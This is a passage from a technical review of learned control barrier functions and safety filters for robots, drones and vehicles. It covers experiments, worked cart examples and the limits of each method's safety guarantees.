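- a predictive filter, which plans a safe trajectory over a limited horizon at every step;
- sum-of-squares synthesis, which constructs a barrier by convex optimisation when the dynamics are polynomials.

All the networks have three layers of 256 neurons, and PNCBF uses at most three rounds of policy iteration. For each filter, the researchers measure the region from which it keeps the system safe and the region in which it leaves the nominal policy some influence, both of which should be large.

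On a double integrator confined between two walls, every method kept some region safe, but only PNCBF came close to the best possible result on both measures. The gap between PNCBF and the other methods was wider on a Segway that had to stay within 2 metres of the origin and tilt by no more than 54 degrees. In both tests, the filter had to keep the system safe under a nominal policy that applied no control and differed from the design policy used in training.

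The largest system is a simulated F-16 fighter with 16 state dimensions and three inputs. The filter must keep it within an altitude band while an adversarial nominal policy steers it nose-first toward the ground. PNCBF again recovered a much larger part of the safe set than the baselines did, although the published comparison shows only a two-dimensional slice of the 16-dimensional space. The filter's quadratic program requires the aircraft to respond linearly to its inputs, but the response to the throttle is nonlinear, so a separate simple controller operates the throttle.

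The fourth task tests policy iteration from a poor initial policy. Two quadcopters, with 12 state dimensions between them, must stay within communication range of each other and avoid a moving obstacle that can fly faster than they can. The initial policy flies them in a circle and ignores both requirements. The quadcopters respond slowly to velocity commands, so they have to start evading early. After two rounds of policy iteration, the fraction of tested states that led to a violation was near zero, 90% lower than for the next best method. No filter could be expected to reach zero, because a violation may be unavoidable from some of the sampled states.

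These results are strong evidence that the method scales, but the size of its advantage depends partly on how the baselines were set up. For the first baseline, the researchers labelled only a set around the resting point as safe, which made it cautious. They ran the predictive filter without the usual requirement that each plan end in a set known to be safe, because they did not assume such a set was available. Both choices are realistic for an engineer facing a new system, but they keep the baselines from performing at their best.

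So and colleagues repeated the quadcopter task on hardware with two custom-built drones and Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, as the moving obstacle. The filter corrected the unsafe policy so that the drones avoided Spot and stayed in range of each other. The demonstration does not provide a failure rate.

The 2026 tutorial by Wang and colleagues compares the learned safe set with the true one, using a simulated car on a race track. The car has five state dimensions, few enough for a grid solver to compute the true safe set. A state is "false safe" if a method accepts it although no controller can keep the car safe from there, and "false unsafe" if a method rejects it although some controller can. Each method then filters the same racing controller, and the tutorial measures progress round the track by counting the gates passed in collision-free runs.

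| Method | False safe | False unsafe | Runs without collision | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solver | – | – | 100% | 80.1 |
| Hand-made barrier that ignores input limits | 25.5% | 12.9% | 68% | 38.7 |
| Network trained on the reachability equation | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 88.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 5.9% | 99% | 85.0 |
| PNCBF | 0.0% | 36.8% | 100% | 90.5 |

PNCBF's only errors were classifying safe states as unsafe, but it made them often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design policy, a simple controller that follows the centre line of the track. A state counts as unsafe if that controller would leave the track from it, even if a better driver could recover. PNCBF still passed more gates than any other method, even the filter built on the true safe set, so progress on this track is a poor measure of how much of the safe set a method has found. The racing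 controller apparently did not need the rejected states, though one that drives closer to the limit might.

### Where the guarantee stops

Both theorems apply to the exact V. The trained network only approximates V, so the network's descent condition must still be verified. Accurate values are not enough, because the filter also uses the network's gradient, which the regression loss does not compare with the gradient of V.

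*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2024) shows that V can be nearly right while its derivative is much less accurate when a program computes V as the largest h over a series of discrete time steps. Suppose a cart approaches a wall at a speed of 1.2 and the program records its position every half second. Under full braking the cart stops after 1.2 seconds, but the recorded position closest to the wall is the one at 1.0 seconds. The computed stopping distance is therefore 0.70 instead of 0.72, but its derivative with respect to speed is 1.0 instead of 1.2. At the edge of the safe set, a filter using this derivative would require an acceleration of 1.2, and the cart can reach only 1. Shorter steps reduce the error, and Knoedler and colleagues also fit a smooth curve through the recorded points so that the maximum can fall between them. A network trained on many such values will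 smooth out some of the error, but its loss doesn't guarantee this.

The theory also has a gap, because a barrier function is smooth by definition and V may not be. If a cart is parked between walls at p = 0 and p = 2 and the design policy leaves it there, V is the negative distance to the nearer wall. Its slope switches from −1 to +1 at the midpoint, so it has no gradient there. V can also jump, as when a ball sits on the crest of a hill between a forbidden valley and a safe one. If the design policy does nothing, a tiny displacement determines which valley the ball ends in. Wang and colleagues therefore restate Theorem 1 with the condition that V is sufficiently regular.

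Kinks in V are a less serious problem than jumps. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) extends the descent condition to functions that are continuous but not smooth. It proves that the functions satisfying this condition are exactly the continuous ones that offer a barrier function's guarantee: from any state inside the set, some permitted sequence of inputs keeps the system inside and limits how fast it approaches the edge. A continuous V qualifies because the design policy supplies such inputs. But the guarantee covers only the existence of suitable inputs. The filter has to find them from the gradient at the current state, and *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) identifies the missing gradient at kinks as a problem for filters of this kind. The theory in *Viscosity CBFs* doesn't cover jumps because it assumes continuity.

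The method needs an accurate model, a limitation that So and colleagues stress. Training can use rollouts from a simulator with unknown equations, but the filter needs f and g because they appear in its constraint. V also describes the simulated system, which may differ from the real one. If the cart's brakes deliver 0.8 instead of 1, a cart at p = 1 with v = −1.41 still has V = 0 according to the model, and the filter responds with full braking. The cart needs a distance of 1.25 to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.6. So and colleagues report that model error was not a major issue in their drone tests, but they warn that it could make the filter unsafe on other systems.

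## Later methods for inaccurate and missing models

The cart with weak brakes hit the wall because V was computed for a cart with perfect brakes. An engineer can keep the model and compute V for the worst model error that seems possible, or drop the equations and learn the effect of an input from experience. Fan's group and others have tried both approaches since 2024.

### Simulating the design policy during operation

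Knoedler and colleagues do without a neural network. Their robust policy barrier function recomputes V at every control step by simulating the design policy from the current state. Model error enters as a disturbance d, an unknown quantity in the equations that may change over time but stays between known limits. The robust value is the largest h that could occur under any such disturbance:

V(x₀) = sup over d(·) and t ≥ 0 of h(x_t)

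Suppose the cart's brakes may deliver between 0.8 and 1 times the braking the filter commands. In the worst case they deliver 0.8 throughout, so V = −p + v²/1.6 for a cart moving towards the wall. At p = 1 and v = −1.41, where the ordinary filter failed, V is now 0.25 and the filter treats the state as unsafe. The highest safe speed at that distance drops to 1.26.

The program cannot simulate every disturbance, so it draws N at random, simulates the design policy under each, and takes the largest h. It draws some of them from the extreme values because the worst case often lies there. For the cart, a single sample with the brakes at their weakest, 0.8, gives the exact answer. If no sample went below 0.9, the filter would accept a speed of 1.34 at p = 1, and a cart with the weakest brakes would need a distance of 1.125 to stop from that speed.

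The simulation must also end at some time T. Knoedler and colleagues prove that, without disturbances, the finite-horizon value is still a barrier function if the worst moment comes before T from every state the filter accepts. A design policy that always brings the system to a safe stop within T meets this condition. T = 0.5 is too short for a cart at p = 0.5 and v = −1.2. Under full braking, the cart moves only 0.475 closer to the wall before the simulation ends, so the filter accepts the state, although the cart needs 0.72 to stop. On a simulated Segway, a horizon of 5 seconds caused failures of this kind, 10 seconds was enough, and 30 seconds made no visible difference.

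Knoedler and colleagues fit a cubic spline through the recorded values of h, which reduces the error that time steps cause in V and its gradient. The bound on the remaining error shrinks with Δt⁴ for V and with Δt³ for its gradient, so halving the time step cuts the gradient's bound to an eighth. For a braking cart, h is a quadratic function of time, which the spline reproduces exactly. In general, the bound also depends on the fourth derivative of h along the trajectory, so a guarantee requires a limit on that derivative too.

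The advantage of all this computation is that nothing needs retraining. If the disturbance limits or the dynamics change, the engineer changes the simulation. Knoedler and colleagues tested the method on a simulated AutoRally car, a one-fifth-scale vehicle, by adding barrier functions to a planner that samples many possible trajectories:

| Controller | Collisions per lap | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
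| Planner alone | 4.53 | 0.80 |
| With a hand-made barrier | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| With the policy barrier, not robust | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| With the robust policy barrier | 1.13 | 0.09 |

Most of the improvement comes from having any barrier at all, and robustness adds little, though it mattered more on real hardware. The researchers modelled a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, as a double integrator and treated everything the model left out as a disturbance in its acceleration. With 64 sampled disturbances and a horizon of 5 seconds, the filter ran at 100 Hz on a laptop. With c = 5, the quadcopter hit an obstacle on all six test trajectories when using the non-robust filter and on none when using the robust filter. The non-robust filter also avoided the obstacle when c was small enough, but it is hard to know in advance how small c must be.

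The method still needs the system's equations and an estimate of the disturbance limits. Its robustness covers only the disturbances that the program sampled, and only up to the horizon. Knoedler and colleagues leave the combined effect of the finite horizon, the time steps and the sampling to future work.

### Unknown dynamics and input limits together

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, drop the equations. Their method, DGPPO, trains groups of robots whose dynamics are unknown and whose inputs are limited. It works in discrete time, where an input u takes the system from state x to a next state x⁺, and the descent condition becomes

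B(x⁺) ≤ (1 − c)B(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0, with c between 0 and 1

A c above 1 would allow B to jump from negative to positive in one step. In a test, the trained policy was unsafe with c = 1.2, while c = 0 made it so cautious that it performed the task worse. Values in between worked about equally well.

The value-function theorem also holds in discrete time, with a shorter proof. Let V(x) be the largest value of h at the present step or any later one under a fixed policy. Then V(x) = max{h(x), V(x⁺)}, so V(x⁺) ≤ V(x). Where V(x) ≤ 0, this gives V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) ≤ (1 − c)V(x), so the condition holds. The proof uses no derivatives, so the kinks and jumps that complicate the continuous-time theorem do not affect it. The guarantee covers only the time steps, not the motion between them.

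A discrete-time filter would be hard to run because B(x⁺) may not be linear in u, so the filter can no longer rely on a quadratic program, and because x⁺ can't be computed in advance when the dynamics are unknown. DGPPO therefore has no filter. It trains the policy to meet the descent condition while minimising the task cost, and the policy being trained is also the design policy. Since that policy chooses only permitted inputs, V reflects the input limits.

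Like SABLAS, DGPPO has to find out how a change in the controller's weights would change the violation, but it needs no nominal model for this. Let C be the amount by which a step breaks the descent condition, or zero if it doesn't. If the policy picks its inputs at random, with probability density π_θ(u|x) for weights θ, then

gradient of the average C = average of C · ∇_θ log π_θ(u|x)

This is the score-function gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. The dynamics affect only C, which the program can calculate from the observed next state. The other factor comes from the policy network. Training with this gradient makes inputs that led to large violations less likely.

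The vehicle from the SABLAS example, 1.5 metres from the wall and allowed to approach at up to 0.5, shows how this works. If its policy draws velocities from a bell curve with mean −0.6 and standard deviation 0.05, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is (u + 0.6)/0.05². A trial at u = −0.55 has a penalty of 0.05 and contributes 0.05 × 20 = 1. A trial at u = −0.65 has a penalty of 0.15 and contributes 0.15 × (−20) = −3. Their average is −1, which matches the gradient from the true equations, while SABLAS with its imperfect model got −0.8. But individual trials vary widely, and the first even has the wrong sign, so averaging out the scatter takes many samples.

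The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, because only then is the next state always on the path that V already accounts for. Under a random policy, an input can lead to a state with a worse value of V than the previous state had. DGPPO therefore runs the system twice, which doubles the number of samples. It trains the policy on a run with random inputs, and trains V on a run that uses the policy's most likely input at every step. When Zhang and colleagues trained V on the random runs instead, both safety and task cost got worse.

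Each robot in a group senses only what is within its sensing radius, so its barrier function has to handle a changing set of neighbours. The network weights each neighbour's contribution. If the weight falls to zero before a neighbour reaches the edge of the radius, its arrival or departure doesn't change the function's value, and under further technical conditions the descent condition still holds. The researchers rely on training to produce such weights. The same barrier function then applies to a group of any size.

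The tests cover seven tasks in three simulators. Each task was run with three robots, and one was also run with five and seven. For every task, the researchers trained each method with three random seeds and ran each result from 32 starting conditions. They count a robot as safe only if it stays safe for the whole run, a stricter measure than the share of safe time that Qin and colleagues used for SABLAS. DGPPO kept nearly 100% of robots safe on all tasks, and its task cost was the lowest among the methods that were about as safe. It used a single set of training parameters, while the competing methods needed different settings for different tasks. However, 96 runs per task are too few to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from zero.

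When Zhang and colleagues used the avoid function h itself as the barrier, the same shortcut as B = −p for the cart, the safety rate fell by about 15% on the object-transport task they tried. They acknowledge that DGPPO needs twice the samples, that they have not considered systems with random dynamics, and that the guarantee requires the descent condition to hold at all states, which is hard to achieve by learning.

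### Learning where safety is possible

Neither method shows whether a failure was avoidable. Yu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* by training a policy alongside a classifier of the starting conditions from which safety is possible. If the dynamics are deterministic, a safe run proves that safety was possible, but a crash may only mean that the policy was poor. The classifier therefore gives extra weight to the proven cases, and training concentrates on conditions that have not yet produced a safe run and on solved ones where the policy has become worse. In simulation, the resulting policies kept the system safe in over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best earlier method. The neural version may not meet the assumptions of the convergence theory. A policy trained this way might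 make a good design policy for PNCBF, which rejected over a third of the safe states on the race track because its design policy was weak.

### A critic in place of a model

DGPPO gives up the filter along with the equations. A group at Princeton and Johns Hopkins keeps the filter by training a critic, a network that takes both a state and a proposed input and estimates how badly things will go afterwards. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the approach to avoiding failures under worst-case disturbances and tests it on a simulated quadruped with 36 state dimensions. With this report's sign convention, the critic is

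Q(x, u, d) = max{h(x), V(x⁺)}

where x⁺ is the state that follows from input u and disturbance d. V here belongs to the best possible controller under the worst disturbance, so the exact function would accept every state that any controller can keep safe. The filter looks for the input closest to the nominal one for which the worst-case Q is at most (1 − c)V(x). To check an input it evaluates networks, and it needs neither f and g nor the gradient of V.

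A filter that only prevents failure can also prevent success. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, extend the method to tasks in which a robot must reach a target safely and then stay there. They first learn from which target states the robot can remain safe, and then from which other states it can reach those. In one test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot has to jump a 25-centimetre gap while the simulator pushes it with forces of up to 30 newtons. In another, a small race car has to overtake opponents and keep the lead. Each filter had 1,000 simulated runs per task:

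| What the filter takes into account | Robot safe | Robot crosses and stays safe | Car completes race without collision | Overtakes per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 85.6% | 0.7% | 98.2% | 1.00 |
| Also reaching the target | 63.4% | 63.3% | 56.8% | 3.59 |
| Also staying there | 86.9% | 86.9% | 98.0% | 9.63 |

The filter that only avoids failure kept the robot on the near side of the gap. The full version also worked in a jump on the real robot.

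Oh and colleagues prove that, with exact value functions, the filter always has a permitted input to choose and the task remains achievable under any disturbance within its limits. Once the robot enters the part of the target where it can remain safe, it stays there. The theorem applies to almost every state from which success is possible, provided that a certain set of borderline states has zero volume. It doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever reach the target, because a nominal policy could delay forever while success remains possible. Oh and colleagues note that the guarantees don't automatically extend to the learned networks, so the 86.9% and 98.0% are measurements. They suggest a later statistical check, which could provide a probabilistic guarantee.

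### Barrier functions learned from camera images

Sometimes even the avoid function is missing. For example, there is no simple formula for whether a robot arm is about to spill an open bag of sweets, although a person can recognise a spill in a picture. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses a latent state, a list of numbers that a network extracts from camera images. A second network learns an avoid function from pictures that people have labelled as failures or non-failures.

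A simple classifier makes a poor avoid function because its output is nearly constant on each side of the boundary and jumps in between. A barrier function built on it gives almost the same score to every input until failure is imminent. Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound on how steep the value function can be:

L_V ≤ L_h · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

L_V, L_h and L_f are Lipschitz constants of the value function, the avoid function and the dynamics, and γ is a discount factor with γL_f < 1. For γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, the value function can be at most 1.8 times as steep as the avoid function. Because this is an upper bound, it shows that a smooth avoid function is enough to make the value function smooth, but not that it is necessary. The evidence against classifiers comes from the experiments. On a simulated car, penalizing steep gradients during training cut the largest jump between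 time steps by 86% without additional labels.

The critic must also evaluate the inputs that the nominal policy will propose. These inputs are rare in data from a cautious safety policy, so the researchers add runs of a task-oriented policy to the training data. When they left out those runs, the arm spilled sweets in 20% of trials in one hardware test.

In the main hardware test, the arm without a filter picked up the bag in 38% of 60 trials and spilled the sweets in the rest. A filter that switches to the safety policy whenever danger is near prevented every spill but still succeeded in only 38% of trials, because the arm often failed to lift the bag. The new filter had no spills and succeeded in 80% of trials. On the simulated car, it raised the share of safe runs from 41% to 100%. Zero spills in 60 trials is still compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. The theorem concerns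 smoothness and assumes perfect state information and deterministic dynamics. The method has no formal safety guarantee, and Nakamura and colleagues say that the learned components rule one out.

### Exact input limits and approximate safety

Vamsi and colleagues guarantee only that the commands stay within the actuator limits. Their filter treats the current input as part of the state and computes how fast to change it. The barrier constraint is linear in that rate of change even when the vehicle responds nonlinearly to the input, so the filter is again a quadratic program. Only the learned barrier constraints in this program can be relaxed. The researchers prove that the program always has a solution and that an input that starts within its limits stays within them. Both results hold however inaccurate the learned networks are, but the safety of the state depends on those networks and is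 only approximate.

The filter relies on a learned dynamics model. SABLAS needs its nominal model to get the effect of the input right, and this effect was measured for the learned model on a simulated race car. The estimated effect pointed in almost exactly the true direction (median cosine similarity 0.99998), with a median relative error of 8.4%. At least on this car, data with randomly varied inputs were enough to get the direction right.

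To label states for the barrier function, the program simulates 22 emergency manoeuvres through the learned model and keeps the one with the most clearance. This makes the labels less cautious than a single design policy would. The method classed 6.5% of the states outside an obstacle as unable to avoid a collision when it used one manoeuvre, and 2.6% when it used 18. Adding more manoeuvres didn't lower the figure further.

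On the double-integrator benchmark where SABLAS often exceeded the actuator limits, the new filter was safe in 100% of episodes, against 98.49% for SABLAS, but reached the goal in only 71%, against 89%. In the racing test at 4 metres per second, a planner without a filter collided or left the track on 12 of 200 layouts. With the filter, it never did either, and it completed practically the same number of runs. A filter using a hand-made barrier, based on an inaccurate, simpler car model without tyre slip, failed on 70 layouts, far more than the planner with no filter.

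At 6 metres per second, the front tyres lose grip, the computed effect of steering on the wall barrier changes sign, and the learned filter steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues think that fixing this requires a filter that plans several steps ahead. They have not yet tested the method on hardware.
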